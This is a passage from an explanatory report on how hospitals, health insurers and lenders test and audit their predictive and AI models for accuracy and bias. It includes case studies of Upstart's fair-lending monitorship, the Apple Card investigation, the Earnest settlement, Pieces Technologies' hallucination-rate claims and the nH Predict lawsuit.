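The poorer hospitals are also less likely to use predictive models at all. In 2024, 86% of hospitals in multi-hospital systems used them, compared with 37% of independent ones. Patients at the poorer hospitals therefore face less risk from an untested model, but also miss any benefit from a good one.

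In 2024, 80% of hospitals with predictive models used some from the company that supplies their electronic records, 52% used some from other companies and 50% had built some themselves. Customers of the leading records vendor were more likely to test models locally. Chang and colleagues don't name this vendor, but it is almost certainly Epic. One reason may be that Epic offers hospitals free software for testing models on their own records. The software is helpful, but it comes from the same company that sells the models.

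Hospitals may also be testing the wrong tools. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias*, hospitals that used models to predict inpatients' risks were more likely to report local testing than those that used them for billing or outpatient follow-up. Nong and colleagues suggest that hospitals wrongly regard administrative tools as low-risk. Billing was the fastest-growing use in the newer survey, rising from 36% to 61% of model-using hospitals in a year. The care-management algorithm that Obermeyer and colleagues studied was an outpatient tool, a kind that hospitals test less often.

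Three-quarters of hospitals said that more than one body was accountable for evaluating models, most often a dedicated AI committee (66%) or department heads (60%). Chang and colleagues compare this to banks' separation of developers, risk staff and internal auditors. The comparison seems generous, because several bodies can share a task without any being independent of the people who chose the model.

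Hospitals' record-keeping may be weaker than their committees. *The VIBE-HI framework* cites a 2025 survey of 650 hospital leaders in which only 22% were confident that they could produce a complete audit trail for their AI within 30 days. Hospitals are also adopting tools that these questions don't cover. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* describes the rapid spread of software that drafts clinical notes from recordings. Sensitivity and AUC have no simple equivalent for this software.

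### Insurers

Sixteen US states used their examination powers to question large health insurers about AI, and 93 companies replied. Humphreys (2025), in *2025 Health Artificial Intelligence (AI)/Machine Learning (ML) Survey Analysis*, reports that 92% used AI, planned to or were exploring it. The equivalent figures from earlier surveys were 88% for car insurers, 70% for home insurers and 58% for life insurers, although the definition of AI varied. Only the health survey asked detailed questions about testing, which 84 companies answered:

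| Does the company... | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|
| test the outcomes of its models for bias? | 63 | 21 |
| audit its models? | 59 | 25 |
| use statistics to infer customers' protected characteristics? | 32 | 52 |
| document the accuracy of its models? | 69 | 15 |
| document its checks for unfair discrimination? | 53 | 31 |

Based on their answers, at least 31 companies test outcomes for bias without inferring race or other protected characteristics. Some may have information that members reported themselves, and others may test only for sex or age. Among those that do infer race, the most common method adds first names to the surname and address calculation that lenders use. One company mentioned speech technology, which would presumably guess race from a customer's voice.

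Insurers used the word "audit" for bias checks, reviews of drift, compliance reviews and independent internal audits, so the 59 companies that audit their models haven't necessarily hired an outside auditor. Nearly 92% of companies said that their governance principles followed those of the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), but only 63% document checks for unfair discrimination.

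Insurers buy much of the AI they would need to test. They developed 10% of their models entirely in-house, and at least 83% involved a third party. Most companies (85%) said their vendor contracts placed no limits on disclosure to regulators, but insurers can't disclose information that a vendor never gave them. Edin Imsirovic of AM Best, a firm that rates insurers' financial strength, told state regulators in August 2026 that rights to test a vendor's system and to be told about updates can be much harder to obtain, according to minutes from the NAIC (2026).

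Imsirovic also said that he had not seen much written documentation of insurers' AI governance. The most consistent answer he got was that a human is in the loop. He suggested asking for an example in which a person had challenged a model's result, changed it or stopped the process. He considered a monitoring dashboard weak evidence if it never leads to any change. AM Best has no formal process for collecting this information, so his impression doesn't refute the survey, but it is a reason for regulators to read the documents as well as count the companies that claim to have them.

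Twelve states have been piloting the National Association of Insurance Commissioners' (NAIC) tool for evaluating insurers' use of AI since March 2026. Regulators chose the companies by factors such as market share and expected reliance on AI, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. Insurers' trade groups heavily criticised the project, according to Hilton in *NAIC's 2026 AI evaluation pilot moves ahead as industry balks*. PYMNTS's *Insurance Regulators Get Schooled on AI Governance* describes a separate framework the NAIC is considering, under which vendors of pricing and underwriting models could have to document how they built and validated them, while insurers would remain responsible for testing. California has started its own survey of insurers' AI, governance and vendors, with replies due on 30 December 2026, according to Insurance Journal's *California Seeks Insurer Input on AI Use,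 Public Workshop Planned* (2026).

### Bank validators and outside firms

No comparable survey covers banks' model validation teams. Black and colleagues describe them briefly, mostly in conflict with fair lending staff. Model risk employees mainly want to preserve a model's performance, while fair lending employees would accept a small loss in performance for a meaningfully narrower gap between groups. Few lenders have a fixed rule for this tradeoff, so the two teams have to negotiate each case. Outsiders can't tell how often validators reject a model, or how often a bank overrules them.

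Banks also hire outside firms. Consultancies such as Charles River Associates and BLDS test lenders' models for disparities, and the largest accounting firms sell broader reviews of AI. The UK government estimated in 2024 that 524 firms in the country supplied AI assurance, including 84 specialists. If a lender commissions a test through its lawyers, legal privilege can keep the findings confidential. This encourages frank advice, but outsiders are least likely to see the most candid reports.

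In health care, a group of researchers proposed a national network of assurance laboratories in 2023. A developer would send its model to a laboratory that holds patient records from several hospitals, and the laboratory would report how well the model performed overall and for different groups. This could help small hospitals that can't run their own tests. The Coalition for Health AI took up the idea, but critics objected that large hospitals and technology companies might end up judging their competitors' products. A laboratory's results may also not apply at a hospital with different patients, as the variation in the Epic sepsis model's performance suggests. Another option is review by an accreditation body such as URAC, a US organisation that accredits health care companies. In 2025 it launched a programme that reviews how organisations manage their AI systems.

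### What an ISO certificate covers

International standards bodies have published three related documents. ISO/IEC 42001 (2023) sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning an organisation's policies, responsibilities and procedures for developing or using AI. ISO/IEC 42005 (2025) gives guidance on impact assessments. ISO/IEC 42006 (2025) sets requirements for the companies that audit and certify organisations against ISO/IEC 42001, including the competence of their auditors.

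A bank that wants a certificate decides which parts of its business the management system will cover, then hires a certification company. Auditors read the bank's policies, interview staff and sample records to see whether the bank follows its own procedures. If they are satisfied, the company issues a certificate that lasts three years, with a lighter audit every year. A national accreditation body, such as the United Kingdom Accreditation Service, can check the certification company. The certification company may not certify a management system that it helped design.

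The certificate gives some information about the bank's management and very little about its credit model. A bank could hold one while using a model with an adverse impact ratio of 0.7, as long as it had identified the disparity and followed its own procedures for handling it. A customer who sees the certificate on a website would probably assume it covers more than it does. Certification under ISO/IEC 42001 also does not by itself show that a product complies with the EU's AI Act.

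### Who pays, who chooses and who sees the result

| Check | Who pays | Who chooses the scope | Who usually sees the findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| A lender's own fair lending test | The lender | Its compliance staff | The lender, and examiners if they ask |
| Examination of a national bank | Banks, through fees to their regulator | The examiners | The bank and its regulator |
| State pilot for insurers | The insurer bears the cost of answering | The state | The insurer and regulators |
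| Consultancy's test | The client | The client | The client and its lawyers |
| ISO/IEC 42001 certification | The organisation seeking the certificate | That organisation, within the standard's rules | The organisation; the public sees only the certificate |
| Academic or newspaper investigation | Grants or the newspaper | The investigators | Anyone |

Confidentiality is common even where a public body does the checking. In the insurance pilot, states protect the answers under their own confidentiality rules, according to Fenwick's *NAIC Expands AI Systems Evaluation Tool Pilot Program to 12 States*. Regulators can still share general lessons. In October 2026, the UK's Financial Conduct Authority published examples of good practice and areas for improvement in *AI in financial services*, drawing partly on its supervision of firms.

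The best evidence on whether it matters who pays auditors comes from pollution control. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to choose and pay their own environmental auditors. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo et al., 2013) describes an experiment in which the regulator assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people repeat some of their measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories then polluted less. Because the experiment changed several things at once, it can't show how much of the effect was due to payment. It is also easier to repeat a measurement of a smokestack than of a credit model. But nothing about AI suggests that auditors would be less tempted to please the client who hires them.

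### Independent auditors or in-house teams

Inioluwa Deborah Raji and colleagues argue for independent auditors in *Outsider Oversight*, which compares audits in finance, environmental protection and health. Independent auditors can investigate harms that a company would prefer not to look for, and they don't need its permission to publish. But they often lack access, and a company may threaten legal action against people who test its systems without consent. The paper proposes a national system for reporting incidents, to help decide what to audit, and an oversight board that would accredit auditors and arrange their access. It also warns that audits alone are unlikely to make companies accountable.

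In-house teams have practical advantages that outside auditors would only partly gain from a legal right of access. They can test a model before anyone uses it, they know what the data means, and they can repeat the test every month. They can also work with the developers to fix a problem, while an outsider can usually only report it. But their employer can overrule them, as executives at lenders can, and people outside the company may never find out.

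The fair lending interviews suggest that lenders' own testing and examination by regulators work best together. Lenders built permanent teams because examiners with legal access might ask for their work, and those teams did far more testing than a handful of examiners could have done. A regulator would only have to repeat enough of the tests to make a false or careless report risky.

A hospital's staff can also audit a vendor's product as outsiders. The University of Michigan researchers who tested Epic's sepsis model worked for the institution whose hospitals had deployed it, so they had the scores and patient records without Epic's help. They were also free to publish. A small rural hospital using the same product has neither the staff nor enough patients to do this, and would gain more from published results from similar hospitals than from a right to audit.

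## What followed from particular audits and investigations

The lending platform Upstart let an outside law firm test its credit model for about three years. It adopted nearly everything the firm recommended except the standard for deciding how much accuracy to give up to narrow a racial gap. Apple's card issuer, a student lender and two health companies instead faced regulators, state attorneys general or plaintiffs, and the public learned much less about how their models performed.

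### Upstart: the agreement

Upstart uses machine learning and information about applicants' education to arrange loans for banks and investors. In February 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center (SBPC), an advocacy group, compared the loan terms of sample graduates. One from Howard University, a historically Black institution, faced higher borrowing costs than one from New York University, according to National Mortgage News' *Upstart says it's improving AI models after report finds race approval disparities*. Upstart disputed the findings, but that December it agreed with SBPC and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, a civil rights organisation, to appoint the law firm Relman Colfax as an independent monitor.

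The NAACP Legal Defense Fund's *Auditing Agreement* (2020) required Upstart to pay for the monitor's work, up to $1.75 million, and to supply the data needed for the tests. The monitor's pay did not depend on its conclusions, and Upstart could dismiss it only for good cause. All sides could comment on drafts, but the monitor had the final say. In return, Upstart could withhold source code that the monitor did not reasonably need, and the public reports could not include specific test results. The reports therefore showed that the adverse impact ratio (AIR) for Black applicants was below 0.90, but not how far below.

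Upstart promised to adopt the monitor's recommendations, and the two advocacy groups promised not to sue it for lending discrimination. If Upstart refused a recommendation, the groups could end the agreement and sue for discrimination, but not ask a court to enforce the recommendation. The agreement also limited recommendations to alternatives that "maintain the Model's predictiveness", but it did not define how much accuracy that required, and the parties never resolved this.

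### Upstart: what the monitor found

Upstart made its most visible change before any testing began. It switched from grouping colleges by their students' average admission test scores to using graduates' average income. It also adjusted the incomes for more than 400 colleges where at least 80% of students belonged to one minority group. If graduates of such a college earned 10% more than the average for these colleges, the model treated the college as 10% above the average for all the others. The monitor tested only the revised model, so its reports can't show whether the change fixed the problem SBPC had raised.

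Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2021) reported the first full results. Upstart's model predicts whether an applicant will default or repay early, uses the prediction to set an interest rate, and rejects the applicant if the rate is above every eligible lender's maximum. The monitor estimated applicants' race from surnames and addresses, and their sex from first names. It treated a disparity as large enough to matter if the adverse impact ratio was below 0.90. The monitor chose a stricter threshold than the four-fifths rule because it reasoned that a fully automated model is easier to adjust and retest than a hiring procedure.

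Only the approval gap for Black applicants crossed the monitor's threshold. Black, Hispanic and female applicants also received somewhat higher interest rates, but these gaps were below the threshold. Upstart's own analysis of the same quarter showed a similar approval gap for Black applicants when judged by the same threshold.

At the time, Upstart had a "no-action letter" from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which shielded it from fair lending charges over its model. The letter required Upstart to test for adverse impact and report the results. In 2019 the CFPB had said that tests of the model showed no disparities requiring further analysis under the compliance plan. The model and applicants had changed by 2021, so the later finding doesn't necessarily conflict with the 2019 one, though readers of the 2019 announcement might not have expected it. The CFPB ended the letter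 in 2022 at the request of Upstart, which wanted to change its models.

The monitor found no good evidence that any single input acted as a proxy for race, national origin, sex or age. It could not check the combinations of inputs that a machine-learning model forms internally, so it did not rule out that a combination acted as a proxy.

### Upstart: how much accuracy to give up

The monitor then searched for a less discriminatory alternative (LDA) by trying different combinations of variables and model settings. Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2022) focused on two candidate models, both of which would have approved more Black applicants.

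| Compared with Upstart's model | Model 2 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Increase in prediction error, in points on Upstart's measure | 4.8 | 15.3 |
| Applicants who would accept a loan | +3.7% | +10.5% |
| Expected profit for lenders and investors | −3.6% | −12.2% |

Model 4 would have brought every tested group's AIR to at least 0.90, but the monitor thought it lost too much accuracy. The monitor would probably have recommended Model 2 if Upstart had not replaced the original model before the analysis was finished. It therefore recommended that Upstart apply the same method, including the monitor's standard for an acceptable loss of accuracy, to future versions.

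Upstart rejected that standard. An invented example shows why. Suppose both models make predictions for five separate portions of the loan data, with these errors:

| Portion | Current model | Alternative | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 970 | 974 | 4 |
| 2 | 990 | 996 | 6 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 1,005 | 5 |
| 4 | 1,010 | 1,014 | 4 |
| 5 | 1,030 | 1,036 | 6 |
| **Average** | **1,000** | **1,005** | **5** |

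Upstart's method compares the models portion by portion. The alternative is worse on all five, and the average difference is about 11 standard errors from zero, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. The monitor's method estimates how much the current model's average error might vary with different data. The standard error here is 10 points, the same as in the monitor's real analysis, so any alternative with an average error of up to 1,010 would be acceptable, and this one passes easily.

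Upstart has the better argument that the alternative model is less accurate. Some portions of the data are harder to predict than others, but they are harder for both models, so this variation is no reason to doubt the difference between them. The monitor's range also depends on how much testing the lender does. The monitor calculated that using 15 portions, as Upstart does, would shrink the range from 10 points to about 5.

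But the monitor had some evidence that this difference, though real, was too small to matter. It trained a simplified version of Upstart's model and a fairer alternative on older loans. The alternative was 8.9 points worse on other loans from the same years, but only 0.4 points worse on loans from early 2019. The test was imperfect because the monitor had used later data, including the 2019 loans, to choose the alternative's variables. In a separate test, Model 2 was as good as Upstart's model at identifying borrowers who would default. It was apparently worse at predicting early repayment, which costs investors interest but doesn't leave the borrower in trouble.

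The profit estimates are harder to dismiss. In them, Upstart would have earned more in fees from the additional loans, while its lenders and investors would have borne the expected loss. Upstart argued that the lenders and investors would take their money elsewhere if its predictions became less accurate. The monitor gave the estimates less weight because they assumed that Upstart's existing predictions were correct, which favours the existing model.

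Some lenders use a more practical standard. They accept a fairer model if it loses no more accuracy than they would let their existing model lose through drift before rebuilding it. This limit doesn't depend on the number of portions in a test. Upstart replied that its business depends more on accuracy than a traditional bank's does.

Relman Colfax, the monitor, conceded in its last report, *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2024), that a court might agree with Upstart. It also warned that a lender that requires a fairer model to be as accurate as its existing one will rarely if ever adopt it, because the existing model has been optimised for the accuracy measure used to compare them.

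### Upstart: what changed

Upstart improved the disparity tests it runs before each model update, adopted the 0.90 threshold and began testing inputs for proxies using a method based on the monitor's. It also capped more of the variables that can reveal an applicant's age. A lender can cap credit history, for example, by treating every history longer than ten years as ten years long.

Upstart said it had developed a better way to search for less discriminatory alternatives, adversarial debiasing, which uses a second model to find group disparities in the first and help reduce them. Citing operating costs, it planned to use this method for disparate impact only when the adverse impact ratio (AIR) fell below 0.80, and an older method when the ratio was between 0.80 and 0.90. The monitor recommended using the new method in both cases, but did not check whether it worked. Upstart also proposed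 lower interest rates for applicants from disadvantaged neighbourhoods, but the monitor and the advocacy groups declined to help design or endorse the programme.

The parties jointly announced the end of the monitorship in the Student Borrower Protection Center's *LDF, SBPC, and Upstart Announce Final Monitorship Report* (2024). In it, Upstart's head of government affairs said the monitor had confirmed that the model "does not lead to pricing disparities". This overstates the result, since the monitor had found disparities in interest rates but considered them too small to pursue. LDF called for more guidance from regulators, but the federal credit rules have since dropped disparate impact. For personal loans, a court applying state law may therefore be more likely than a federal regulator to decide how much accuracy a lender must give up to reduce disparities.

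### Apple Card

In November 2019 a technology entrepreneur complained on Twitter that Apple Card had offered him a credit limit 20 times his wife's, although they filed joint tax returns. An Apple co-founder reported a similar difference. Goldman Sachs, which made the lending decisions, raised both women's limits within days and dropped a rule that made new customers wait six months to appeal.

The New York State Department of Financial Services then investigated. It reviewed several thousand pages of records, interviewed people who had complained, and analysed data on nearly 400,000 New York applicants. Its *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021) concluded that men and women with equivalent credit characteristics had similar outcomes, and found no evidence of disparate treatment or disparate impact. Goldman could explain its decision on every complaint submitted to the department. Spouses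 who shared a bank account often had different credit records, for example because only one of them was named on the mortgage. Apple Card also did not let customers add a spouse as an authorised user, so each spouse had to qualify alone.

The evidence that the bank did not treat applicants unequally is fairly strong, because the regulator had the bank's own data and a large sample. The regulator's conclusion on disparate impact is weaker. It compared applicants with similar credit characteristics, whereas Upstart's monitor deliberately made no such adjustment when it measured disparities. Adjusting for credit characteristics can hide a gap that they cause, as in the earlier mortgage example. The regulator did not publish men's and women's overall approval rates or average limits, so outsiders can't calculate an AIR. It also did not report searching for an LDA itself.

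The regulator did criticise Goldman's customer service. Federal law requires lenders to explain a refusal, but not a low credit limit, and Apple's staff could not tell the entrepreneur why his wife's was so low. The regulator thought Goldman had rushed the launch and not prepared for results that would surprise people. Apple's website now describes the data that Goldman used to set credit terms. In June 2020 the companies also started a programme that told some refused applicants how to qualify. By March 2021 more than 70,000 people had enrolled and nearly 5,000 had received a card.

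In *Goldman Sachs Bank USA*, the CFPB later ordered Goldman to pay $19.8 million to customers and a $45 million penalty over Apple Card. The order was for misleading customers about paying for Apple devices in instalments and about refunds, not for the conduct investigated earlier.

### Earnest Operations

Earnest Operations makes and refinances student loans. The Massachusetts attorney general investigated its lending and announced a $2.5 million settlement in July 2025 (*AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender*, 2025). Earnest denied breaking the law, and no court ruled on the allegations.

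The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office's *Assurance of Discontinuance* draws on internal messages and policies that an auditor querying the model would not see. According to the attorney general, the lender Earnest never tested its models for disparate impact. Until 2017, its refinancing model used the average default rate at an applicant's college, which made Black and Hispanic applicants more likely to lose points than white applicants. Until 2018, underwriters could override the model's decisions and interest rates, with no written policy on when to do so. Earnest then designed its model for new student loans at least partly to reproduce its earlier refinancing decisions, so those decisions may have influenced new applicants' results.

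Explanations to refused applicants were also unreliable. Employees chose the reasons from a menu, and when the real one was missing, they picked another. When Earnest tried to generate reasons automatically, the software sometimes failed, and an employee had to work out why an applicant had been refused without being able to see how the model had produced that result.

Earnest agreed to test its lending models and automatic refusal rules for discrimination every year, and again after events such as a model update or a credible complaint from an employee. It must keep an inventory of each model's training data, settings and test results, use interpretable models, and check that the reasons it gives for refusals are accurate. It also agreed to stop using college default rates and rankings, and to stop automatically refusing applicants who are neither citizens nor green card holders. Upstart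 kept using information about applicants' colleges but adjusted it.

The settlement lets Earnest choose the disparity measure and threshold and run the tests itself. The attorney general can demand raw data on Massachusetts customers and take Earnest to court if it doesn't comply, which is more than Upstart's monitor could do. But Earnest had up to 330 days from the start of the settlement to review its practices, correct them and submit its first report. The reports go to the attorney general, so applicants may never learn whether the tests found a disparity.

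### Pieces Technologies

Pieces Technologies sells software that drafts summaries of hospital patients' records. It advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one per 100,000, where a hallucination is a false or misleading statement in the model's output. Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising* reports that at least four major Texas hospitals used the software. The state's attorney general alleged that the advertised rates were probably inaccurate and may have broken the law against deceptive trade practices. His office announced a settlement in September 2024.

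By the earlier calculation for rare faults, reviewers trying to verify an error rate that low would have to check about 300,000 summaries without finding a severe hallucination. At five minutes per summary, that would take one person more than 12 years of full-time work. Pieces had produced over 5.4 million summaries, enough for such a check, but a hospital could not have repeated it before buying the product. The rate also depends on which errors count as severe and who decides.

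Pieces must explain in its marketing what its accuracy measures mean and how it calculates them. It can instead have an auditor substantiate its claims, according to Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI*. Mondaq's *Generative AI Healthcare Company Settles With Texas AG* adds that the company must disclose known risks of error. The agreement lasts five years but could end sooner. Pieces told HIPAA Journal that it had stated its hallucination rate accurately and that the attorney general's press release misrepresented the agreement.

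Disclosure helps a hospital that knows what to ask. For instance, if Pieces explains that a second model, not a doctor, checks for hallucinations, the hospital can ask how many that model misses. But the settlement does not set a maximum error rate.

### UnitedHealth and nH Predict

In November 2023 the estates of two patients sued the insurer UnitedHealth in a federal court in Minnesota. They allege that UnitedHealth used estimates from nH Predict, a tool that estimates how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital, to stop paying for nursing home care that doctors considered necessary. UnitedHealth says it uses the tool to help staff and families plan care, not to make coverage decisions.

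The complaint's best-known claim is that the tool has a 90% error rate. That figure is the share of appealed refusals that were reversed, and the plaintiffs also say that only about 0.2% of patients appeal. At those rates, 10,000 refusals would lead to 20 appeals and 18 reversals, leaving 9,980 refusals unreviewed. Patients with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the true error rate could be far below 90%. But many patients may be too ill to appeal, and their refusals could also be wrong.

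In February 2025 the judge dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them, but let the claims for breach of contract continue. UnitedHealth's plan documents had told members that clinical staff or doctors would make coverage decisions. The plaintiffs therefore have to prove only that UnitedHealth used nH Predict to make those decisions instead, not that the tool is inaccurate. To do this they need internal instructions and records of how often staff departed from the tool's estimates, which a test of the model alone would not provide but a lawsuit can force a company to disclose.

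### Why the outcomes differed

Better access to data changed what investigators found, sometimes in the company's favor. SBPC could compare only sample applicants and was concerned about prices, but the monitor, using Upstart's data, found that the larger gap was in approvals. After the regulator compared hundreds of thousands of Apple Card applicants, the complaints no longer looked like strong evidence of sex discrimination.

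Companies' responses depended largely on what they stood to lose. Goldman changed its appeals policy within days because of bad publicity, well before the regulator reached a conclusion. Upstart accepted many new tests but refused a standard that threatened its investors' returns. The advocacy groups could respond only by ending the agreement or suing. Earnest has to keep testing because the attorney general can return to court.

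None of these cases shows how common discriminatory or inaccurate models are. People who complained about Apple Card mostly had good access to credit elsewhere, and applicants with fewer options may not have known that anything was wrong. Upstart volunteered for more scrutiny than most lenders would accept, so other lenders may have similar problems that are less visible. Relman Colfax said that, in its experience, it is "not unusual" for a credit model to have a significant disparity for at least one group before anyone looks for an alternative. But that firm's experience is limited to the models it has tested. Lenders that never test their models may well have larger disparities, and Massachusetts says Earnest was one such lender.
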